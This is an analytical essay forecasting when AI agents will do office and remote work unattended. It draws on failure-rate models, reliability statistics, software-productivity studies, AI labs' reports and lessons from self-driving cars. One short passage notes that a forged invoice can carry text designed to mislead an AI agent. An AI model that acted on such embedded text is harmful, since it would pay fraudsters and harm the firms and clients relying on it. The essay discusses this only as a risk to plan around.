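The half-life formula assumes that a single failure ruins the task, but real agents can often notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent repairs nine mistakes out of ten, however long the task, its half-life becomes ten times longer. Its failure rate is still constant, so the formula still applies. The formula becomes inaccurate when the chance of repair changes with the length of the work. A bookkeeper who posts a wrong entry on the third of the month may discover it while reconciling the bank statement on the thirtieth. Longer assignments can include more such checks, so the success rate falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts. It falls faster if an agent builds on an unnoticed mistake and makes further ones as a result.

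People seem to benefit from correcting their mistakes as they work. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their failure rate had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that the figures pool people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected their mistakes.

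Pooling different tasks has the same effect. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 64 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours. Although the failure rate is constant within each task, 27% of attempts fail in the first four hours, 20% of the remaining attempts fail in the next four, and 14% of those still left fail in the four after that. The overall failure rate falls because attempts at hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly attempts at easy ones, and not because the agent is getting more careful.

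Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations, because a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Repeated attempts at the same task offer a better test. At a constant failure rate, completing a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for four successes should be a quarter of the usual one. Zhao cites a measurement by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon shrinks by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, so agents are more consistent on a given task than a constant failure rate predicts.

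Zhao's own analysis found no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. For five leading systems in METR's older data, it suggested that they rise, although in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao notes that tasks could also become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. The test assumes that attempts don't share a hidden cause of failure, such as a broken server, and the data can't confirm that. Repairing mistakes may well be important, but METR's curves are weak evidence of it.

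Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found an agent's attempts at a METR task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. So a 50% success rate across many tasks often means the agent nearly always completes some tasks and nearly always fails others. Whatever the cause of this consistency, an employer who can tell which tasks are which could hand over the ones the agent reliably completes long before its average success rate reaches 99%.

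### Mean time between failures

Engineers often state reliability as mean time between failures, the average working time from one failure to the next. If this mean is M and the failure rate is constant, the chance of working for a time t without failing is e^(−t/M). That chance is one half when t = M × ln 2, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 times the mean time between failures. The horizon is shorter than the mean because a few very long runs pull the mean up.

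The half-life formula can also convert a horizon into a failure rate. A 16-hour horizon means a fatal mistake about every 23 hours of human working time, or roughly every three working days. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would fail every 2.3 hours, and a company running 100 such agents would have a failure every minute and a half. Karpathy and Patel made a similar point about programming, that an agent writing code continuously reaches its next serious error much sooner than a person with the same error rate.

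METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used the conversion in 2025 to compare Tesla's supervised driving software with AI systems that do other tasks. It took the average distance drivers recorded between the times they had to take over, converted it to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and multiplied by ln 2. The resulting horizon was growing by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. At that pace, each nine takes five and a half years. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years would be much faster, but he wasn't sure of the number, and he may have been counting different failures. Drivers may also use the software mainly where they expect it to work, which would skew METR's figure.

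### Why reliability takes so long to prove

A system may be reliable enough before anyone can show that it is. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States then had 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A test fleet that covered a million miles without a death would have provided almost no evidence that it was as safe, because human drivers usually cover a million miles without one too.

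If the failure rate is p per mile, the chance of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual standard of 95% confidence requires a record so long that a system with failure rate p would have had only a 5% chance of producing it. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that a self-driving car's death rate is below the human rate would therefore take 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Less serious events take far fewer miles to test. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower injury rate.

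Waymo's larger fleet, at the 190 to 270 million miles a year estimated above, would cover 275 million miles in a year to a year and a half. But a single death would increase the required distance, and Waymo keeps changing its software, so the miles would not all be evidence about the same system. Measuring the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would require a fleet as safe as human drivers to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. Their fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. A contributor to the engineers' mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepted the calculation but questioned the size of the fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would finish in 14 years.

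Office work allows much faster testing, because a large firm may process thousands of cases a week. The table gives the approximate number of cases needed for 95% confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 |

Suppose an accounting firm wants evidence that AI makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1% of monthly closings, which involve reconciling and finishing a client's books. It needs 300 closings in a row without a serious mistake. With 50 clients, that takes six months, and by then the developer may have replaced the AI model. A firm with 5,000 clients could collect the evidence in one month.

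Even a good system could easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. The firm would have to allow a few errors and test many more cases. The test cases also need to resemble future work. Three hundred closings for similar cafés are weak evidence that the AI can handle a closing for a building contractor. And if the AI misreads one supplier's invoices, it may repeat the mistake for every client who buys from that supplier.

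The rule also limits what published tests can establish. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, so passing them all would show only that an agent's failure rate on similar projects is probably below 1.25%. An employer who needs a lower rate will have to run a larger trial, with people checking the results.

### What sets the bar in each kind of work

No single success rate makes AI ready for unattended work. If AI saves an amount s on each case compared with a person, and an average error costs c, replacing the person pays as long as:

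AI's error rate < the person's error rate + s/c

The cost c of an error depends on how much harm it does, whether anyone notices it in time and whether they can undo it. Suppose an unnoticed wrong payment costs $500, a noticed one costs $25 to reverse, and the firm notices 80% of them. An average error then costs 0.2 × $500 + 0.8 × $25 = $120. The other costs in the table are also invented.

| Task | Saving per case | Average cost of an error | Extra errors AI can make and still save money |
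|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting an incoming email | $0.50 | $2 | 25 per 100 cases |
| Paying an invoice | $5 | $120 | 4 per 100 cases |
| Deleting a former client's records | $20 | $50,000 | 4 per 10,000 cases |

Sorting email may not require even 90% reliability, while deleting records may require 99.9% or more. A single occupation or skill can include both kinds of task. Karpathy contrasts casual programming, where a mistake does little harm, with production software, where a mistake could expose millions of people's Social Security numbers.

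How easily an error is noticed may matter as much as the harm it does. A program crash is obvious, but a plausible figure in the wrong column may go unnoticed until an audit. Faisal reports that the newest AI systems still fall short of people on work that depends on judgement instead of a checkable answer. Errors in such work are also the hardest to see, so unattended AI is likely to arrive there later.

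A system that can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong can work unattended on the rest, even if it is much less reliable overall. Suppose AI processes 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong. If it sets aside 250 for a person, including 95 of the 100 errors, the other 750 contain only 5 errors, a rate of 0.7%. The AI could then handle three quarters of the invoices unattended, despite being right only 90% of the time overall. If it set aside 250 at random, the error rate on the rest would still be about 10%.

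People can correct many office errors later, but some actions can't be undone. In Epoch AI's trial, for example, OpenAI's browser agent nearly sent a newsletter to ten thousand subscribers. Employers can accept a less reliable system if they add a delay before such actions take effect, provided that somebody would notice an error in time.

How reliable a system must be also depends on how often people make mistakes, which is hard to know even for driving. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but estimate 382 when they include unreported crashes. A driverless fleet with 250 crashes per 100 million miles would look worse than human drivers by the first figure and better by the second. Employers face the same problem if they have people check every result from an AI but know only about the clerks' mistakes that somebody happened to find.

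## From helping a worker to doing the job

AI can do most of the steps in a job for years without employers cutting staff, as autopilots have done in airline cockpits. A forecaster can tell assistance from automation by measuring the human time spent on each finished piece of work, including writing instructions, checking results and correcting them. Assistance lowers that time, and automation brings it close to zero. The share of work done with AI doesn't show the difference, because a bookkeeper who checks every line of an AI draft and one who never opens it both use AI for all their entries.

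Programmers can also use AI heavily and gain little. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained software to recognise AI-written functions in the public work of 160,097 programmers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Yet Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised programmers' output by only 3.6% by the end of 2024. Beginners used AI more than experienced programmers did, but hardly benefited.

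### When delegation pays

Suppose a person can do a task at cost h. An AI system attempts it at cost a, the person checks the result at cost c, and if the attempt has failed, the person does the task from scratch. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the average cost is a + c + (1 − p)h. That is less than h when:

p > (a + c) / h

If using the AI costs 5% as much as paying a human to do the task, and checking its work costs another 25%, delegating the task saves money once the AI succeeds more than 30% of the time, so an AI that fails at two tasks out of three can still be worth using.

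This rule assumes that the checker catches every failure and rejects no good work, and that a failed attempt neither helps nor slows the person who then does the task. If fixing a failed draft takes only half as long as starting again, delegation saves time at any success rate. If the person has to untangle the draft first, and this makes the task take 20% longer, delegation saves time only when the success rate is above 42%. The checking time should also include time spent writing instructions.

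AI is not always cheap, either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR test involving a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Each 1% improvement took human contributors about $2,500 of work. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, made only small contributions.

Without a checker, failures reach the client. If an undetected error costs L, the average cost of using AI is a + (1 − p)L, and AI beats the person when:

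p > 1 − (h − a) / L

If an error costs 20 times as much as having a person do the task, the earlier rule for unattended work requires about 95% reliability, assuming people make no errors. If people make the same error 2% of the time, the required reliability falls to about 93%.

But an employer who already has someone checking the AI's work should compare unattended AI with checked AI, which is much cheaper than a person working alone. Dropping the check saves c on every task and costs an extra L − h on every failure, so it saves money overall only when p > 1 − c / (L − h). With the same numbers, p must exceed 98.7%. The human cost in the table is $100.

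| AI's success rate | Person alone | AI with checking | Unattended AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 | $110 | $1,605 |
| 50% | $100 | $80 | $1,005 |
| 90% | $100 | $40 | $205 |
| 95% | $100 | $35 | $105 |
| 99% | $100 | $31 | $25 |

In this example, assistance is the cheapest arrangement when the AI's success rate is between 30% and 98.7%. Under the half-life formula, an AI system needs about 6.5 doublings of its time horizon to cross that range on tasks of a fixed length. At four months per doubling, this takes a little over two years. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on (k = 0.6), it takes about three and a half years. A task can therefore stay in the assistance stage for years even while AI improves quickly.

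Real checks also miss failures. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a METR study in which four developers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to software projects they maintained. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected good human work. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem at all. A company that relied on those tests alone would be closer to using AI unattended than it realised, and would have to deal with the errors later.

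### How much the remaining tasks limit the gain

If AI takes over a share f of the time a job requires, and a person still does the rest at the old pace, output per person can rise by a factor of at most:

1 / (1 − f)

Automating 80% of a worker's time gives at most a fivefold gain, even if the AI is free and instant. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If the worker also has to check the AI's work, and checking takes a quarter of the time the automated work used to take, the worker still spends 40% of the original time and the gain is only 2.5-fold.

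The limit on productivity gains rises fastest as the last few tasks are automated. Raising the automated share from 80% to 90% lifts the limit from fivefold to tenfold, and raising it to 99% allows a hundredfold gain. Modest productivity gains today are therefore consistent with very large ones later, if AI learns to do the remaining tasks. The formula assumes that a job needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. A firm can ease the limit by doing more of the tasks AI has automated, although extra drafts or prototypes may not be worth much.

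### Bundled jobs and the O-ring argument

The economist Michael Kremer gave a reason in 1993 why a weak performance on one task can matter more than its share of the working day. He named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of a product depends on the quality of every task multiplied together:

value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

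V is the value when everything goes right, and each q is the chance that one task goes right. Suppose a firm's bookkeeper does five tasks, each correctly 99% of the time, and a client pays $100 for a correct set of accounts but nothing for a faulty one. The accounts are worth $95.10 on average. If an AI system takes over one task and gets it right 90% of the time, their average value falls to $86.45. If the bookkeeper's time on that task costs $8, the firm loses $8.65 in revenue to save $8, so it is worse off even if the AI is free.

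The argument also implies that partial automation can make the remaining person more valuable. Once AI does four of the five tasks well, a mistake on the fifth spoils the work on the other four, so the firm has good reason to pay for someone careful. That person also has more time to get the fifth task right.

Toner identifies dealing with anyone trying to deceive the system as one kind of task that could remain with people. An AI agent may process honest invoices very well and still accept a forged one containing text designed to mislead it. A bookkeeper currently handles both, often without knowing in advance which are forged.

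The best reply to the O-ring argument is that employers can split jobs up. They bundled these tasks because it suited human workers, and AI changes which bundle is cheapest. An accounting firm could let AI handle the ordinary entries for 500 clients and send all the odd ones to a small team, much as Waymo has remote staff help its cars with difficult situations. If the odd entries took up a fifth of the old working time, the firm would still need people to handle them, but only a fifth as many as before.

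Splitting a job works badly when people learn things from one task that they need for another. The bookkeeper who has read a client's invoices for ten years may recognise a strange expense that someone in a central team would have to ask about. Radiologists also kept many duties that depend on knowing the patient as well as the image. The reply is probably right about high-volume work with standard records, including much of bookkeeping, but weaker for jobs like that of Toner's colleague, who relies on personal relationships to get exceptions approved. Even where splitting works, employers have to redesign the job first. Some forecasters expect AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that makes this unnecessary, but Toner doubts it because AI's abilities may remain very uneven.

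### What AI has done for software developers

Software development is the best place to test these arguments, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from projects they regularly worked on. According to eWeek's *Surprise*, the developers could use AI only on tasks chosen at random. They expected AI to cut their time by about 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, reports that the developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster.

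METR (2026) gives a range of 2% to 39% for that slowdown. It also reports on a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both ranges include zero effect.

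METR's follow-up probably underestimates the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is good evidence that it had become useful, but it doesn't show that AI could do the tasks on its own.

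Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but depend on people's impressions. In METR's 2026 survey of AI use, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. The 2025 trial found that AI slowed participants down even though they believed it had sped them up, so the survey estimates are weak evidence of how large the gain was.

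The largest gains come from a company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

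He and colleagues attribute only part of that 2.09-fold rise to AI. Comparing each developer's output with their earlier output and with coworkers' output in the same month gave a 1.46-fold gain. Two stricter methods gave an average gain of only 14% to 18%, although they probably understate an effect that grows with experience. The company had placed no limit on AI spending, so most firms would probably gain less. In April 2026, the company spent $856 per developer on its main AI tool. Assuming a developer costs $15,000 a month, that is about 6% of the developer's cost, close to the 5% in the break-even example.

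The gains from AI coding tools are smaller at stages of work closer to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched programmers who adopted AI with similar programmers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people. The table gives their estimates for people who had adopted every generation of AI coding tools.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
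|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps. They explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each stage, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. For illustration, give the two equal weight:

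Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is the final output, A is what AI produces and H is human effort, all starting at 1. If A grows without limit and H stays at 1, Y rises only to 1.26.

Counting releases would understate progress if each release now contained more improvements, but another study makes this less likely. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University analysed data from more than 700 software companies, including records of finished tasks. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the amount of code rose by 30% after companies introduced AI agents, but the number, size and complexity of completed tasks did not change significantly. Pull requests took 49% longer to be merged, and reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often. The data end in March 2026, so they are weak evidence about agents released since then.

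### The laboratories' figures on their own work

AI companies use the strongest models, often months before anyone else, and their staff know how to get the most out of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

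Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output by increasing the amount of code eightfold, assuming each line was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even on his figures, total output grew much less than the amount of code, as the limit on speed-up implies.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", a measure that comes closer to automation. The share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But people still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The rapid rise is important evidence about the direction of change, but the 26% figure is hard to compare with anything outside Anthropic.

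METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly working as a research assistant under people's control. Employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were even roughly right about their own tasks, something such as computing power or the decisions people still made must have held back the overall pace.

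Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted its finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

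The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance AI research by March 2028. To judge whether such a model works unattended, a forecaster would need to know how often people step in, because a success rate may include tasks on which the AI had help. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of research tasks but need help with half of those (both figures are invented). They then complete only 30% unaided, so a forecaster who enters 60% into the rule for unattended work will get the wrong answer.

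Work outside programming has changed less, even at Anthropic. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits per engineer rose 5.1-fold and contracts per legal employee rose 3.1-fold, but invoices per accounts payable employee rose only 1.4-fold. Processing invoices is the closest of the three to bookkeeping, and the 1.4-fold rise implies that each invoice still took about 70% as much human time as before. Anthropic was also growing very quickly, so some of these employees may simply have been busier.

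### Firms, profits and young workers

Most firms are at an earlier stage. In *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents, and 39% reported an effect of any size on operating profit. Large savings on wages would probably have raised the 39% figure, so the survey is evidence against widespread automation in 2025. It is weak evidence about later years, because agents have improved since then and companies often pay for new systems and retraining before they save anything.

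Growth in the number of firms using AI is a poor guide to automation. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, but a firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has automated its accounts department. Suppose the share of firms using AI rose from 20% to 25% in a year (invented figures). A logistic curve through those two points takes about 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of firms using AI for any purpose. The transition to automation could start later and take longer.

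Employment figures for young workers are more worrying. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. AI is one possible cause, since it does many of the simple tasks firms used to give beginners. But software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which affected many of the same jobs. Employers may also be hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve, in which case the decline reflects their forecasts rather than what AI can do now.

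Some firms do say AI is the reason. Financial Express reports that junior employees' share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and that about a third of its machine-learning managers had hired less because of AI. Anthropic also interviewed 58 of its customers. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese news report from November 2026, says that employees had lost their jobs to automation at only two of these firms, but about two thirds had reduced hiring because of AI. Ten had hired more because of it, and nine had cut outsourcing.

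That pattern could explain why young people are affected while overall employment barely changes, because a hiring freeze mostly hurts people who don't have a job yet. But Anthropic's customers are not typical firms. Chen and Stratton found no clear effect of AI agents on total employment at the software companies they studied. AI probably accounts for some of the decline among young workers, but none of these sources shows how much. Even if AI caused all of it, it could have done so by helping experienced employees do the work that firms once gave to beginners.

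### Signs that assistance is becoming automation

A fall in the time people spend checking work is an early sign of automation, provided that errors don't rise. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. People wrote review comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The company didn't have to undo changes more often than before, which suggests that the lighter checking did no obvious harm. But this measure would miss problems that appear slowly, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change.

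Less checking can also mean that people are too busy. Each reviewer at that company had about twice as many pull requests to handle. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. It fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents. This group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference between them and other contributors comes from the people and not from AI.

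A better measure is how often people have to correct an agent in the middle of a task. Anthropic reports that Claude completed 76% of its staff's most open-ended programming tasks without correction in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, and the Remote Labor Index showed that AI judges can be very lenient. The improvement is large enough that some of it is probably real, but a 76% success rate is still low enough that checking the work is clearly worthwhile.

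The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how much attention each agent needs. If an agent needs five minutes of attention per hour, one person can supervise at most 12. At one minute per hour, the limit is 60. The practical number is lower, because several agents may need help at once. Financial Express reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working about six hours for every human hour, and 19 in research. Those ratios would be strong evidence of automation if most of the agents' work were usable, but the total also includes hours spent on failed experiments.

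Measuring output per person avoids that problem. Epoch AI studied 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and estimated how long an engineer would have needed to do each day's work. The share of working days on which a contributor produced at least 12 hours' worth of work rose from 7% in late 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI cautions that this doesn't prove AI caused the increase. Three quarters of working days were still below that level, even at a company with strong reasons to use AI as much as it can.

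Contracts may eventually provide clearer evidence than any of these measures. If suppliers start selling a month's finished accounts at a fixed price and agree to pay for mistakes, they will lose money unless errors are rare or cheap to correct. A forecaster would still need to know how many people the supplier employs to check the accounts before the client sees them.

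## Which lessons of driving apply to remote work

Forecasters who expect the automation of remote work to take decades often point to driving, on the assumption that whatever delayed self-driving cars will also delay office software. Some causes of that delay, such as the need to build vehicles, clearly don't apply to remote work. Others do, and office work has at least one obstacle that driving doesn't. It is therefore safer to consider each cause separately than to assume the same ten-year gap that separated Google's demonstrations from Waymo's public service.

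### Danger and the time to check

A car at 60 miles an hour travels 88 feet in a second. If its software misjudges a pedestrian, nobody can review the decision before it takes effect, and someone may die. Most remote work is less dangerous and less hurried, so people have time to catch mistakes.

Paul Christiano (2023), looking back on his lost bets, argued that reliability will hold back most jobs less than it held back driving. Even when people do it, driving depends on vigilance more than most jobs do. Most minutes are easy, but the driver has to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Software engineers can write tests and think carefully about their code instead of making a long series of snap judgements. He thinks the exceptional moments that matter in their work are more often opportunities to take than disasters to avoid.

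Karpathy disagrees about software. He told Patel that mistakes in production code, like mistakes in driving, can do serious harm, and that the harm from a software error is "almost unbounded". He also thinks general software engineering covers a wider range of situations than driving.

Christiano and Karpathy disagree less than they seem to, because Christiano is mainly discussing whether people can catch a mistake in time and Karpathy is discussing the damage if they don't. A programmer may have hours to find a security flaw, but one that gets through can expose every customer at once. Review also works better in some jobs than in others. Karpathy notes that programmers have tools that show exactly what an agent changed in the code, while nobody has built an equivalent for slides. Christiano's argument therefore justifies a shorter forecast for work that people can check quickly, but a much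 smaller reduction for work that takes nearly as long to check as to do.

Christiano also concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than outsiders would guess from academic test scores, which favours longer forecasts. He underestimated the gap in driving, and made similar mistakes about machine learning before he worked in the field. This is compatible with his view of reliability, since an office system may need fewer nines than a car and still be further from good enough than its scores suggest. Epoch AI's trials are consistent with such a gap, since the leading models still produced work that needed correcting. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports a proposal by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy.

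### Rare situations

In 2019 Brooks told a reader that driverless cars already performed well in the average case and that rare cases were delaying them. Rare cases can still disrupt a mature service, as a power cut in San Francisco showed on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and so many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that Waymo had too few people on duty. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step in its early days and would now let the cars act more decisively.

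An office service could run into the same problem. Suppose AI keeps the books for 1,000 clients, and each client's accounts need ten minutes of human help a week. That adds up to 167 hours a week, which five people can handle. But if a large bank changes the format of its statements and all 1,000 accounts need help on the same morning, the same five people would need just over four working days to clear the queue. A company that staffed for the average would leave many clients waiting for days.

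Clients would probably tolerate a four-day delay in office work, except near a payroll or tax deadline. An unpaid invoice can sit in a folder, whereas a car that stops to wait for help blocks the road. Office work is harder when the AI doesn't recognise a case as unusual, because a forged invoice may look like all the others, while a dark traffic light is easy to notice. Differences in how rare situations can be handled should therefore make the forecast for office work only a little shorter than the one for driving.

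### Chips, vehicles and permits

A driverless car has to carry a computer that reacts almost instantly and runs off the car's battery. A commenter under Christiano's essay roughly calculated that a 36-watt Tesla chip uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours over ten hours of driving, or about 0.7% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. At the same efficiency, ten times the computing power would use 6.5% of the battery, and a hundred times would use 65%. Patel guessed that the models in cars have only tens of millions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Karpathy put the leading language models at about a trillion.

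An office agent can use a far larger model in a data centre than a self-driving car can use on board, and it can spend an hour on a problem. Karpathy agreed that this difference is real, but he expects large-scale knowledge work to need a huge amount of computing power too. It is unclear how much the limits on computing power and time delayed self-driving cars, so this difference justifies only a small change to the forecast.

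The cost of vehicles is a good reason to expect remote work to be automated faster than driving. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that Waymo's technology basically works but that making most taxis driverless will still take years, partly because factories take time to build. AI software avoids most of that delay. Karpathy, who is otherwise cautious about the speed of automation, grants that work involving only information is "a million times easier" than anything physical.

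Delivery robots offer a partial test of whether danger explains the slow spread of driverless cars, because they are much less dangerous than cars. Starship's robots carry food along pavements at about four miles an hour and can stop whenever they are confused. According to figures collected by commenters on Christiano's essay, the company had made 500,000 deliveries by June 2020, 2 million by October 2021 and 4 million by April 2023. The average monthly rate therefore rose only from about 94,000 in the first interval to 111,000 in the second. Lee had expected the robots to be everywhere after he saw them work six years earlier. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back. If he is right, removing the danger is not enough to make automation spread quickly when each unit is still a physical machine. The case supports forecasting faster automation for remote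 work, which avoids the costs of physical machines, but it also weakens the claim that danger alone explains the slow spread of driverless cars.

Permission matters less for automating remote work than for self-driving cars, but it still matters. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets because the cars caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency services and sometimes injured bystanders. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) adds that Waymo's cars caused hours of congestion in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 and that city administrations are still complaining. A translation service doesn't need a permit from each city, but an AI system for medicine or auditing may need a regulator's approval, and almost any system needs approval from the customer's own security and legal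 staff.

Residents have also disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them. Karpathy wonders what the equivalent will be in other fields. Employees might, for example, decline to write down what they know.

Liability for self-driving cars is hard to separate from danger, since Cruise lost its permits after one serious accident. Removing the driver removes the person who would normally answer for a crash. In remote work, suppliers and customers can often settle by contract who pays for errors such as a bad translation. Where the law requires a qualified person to sign the result, that person has good reason to keep checking it. Liability should therefore delay automation less in most remote work than in driving, but not in licensed professions.

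### Learning from real use

Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, make the most detailed case that driving's slow progress will recur elsewhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare driving with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving software also improved in cycles, as better software let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced data for improving the software further. But this process took over two decades because safety limited how much companies could expand the driving in each cycle.

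Real use also exposes problems that a test designer probably wouldn't think of. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another, annoying the neighbours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a weaker version of the same limit in offices. A mistake in customer service does much less harm than a crash, but still too much for a company to let an agent learn freely by trial and error on its customers. Much of what employees know is unwritten, and privacy rules restrict what firms can share. AI developers may therefore have to repeat the learning process in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation.

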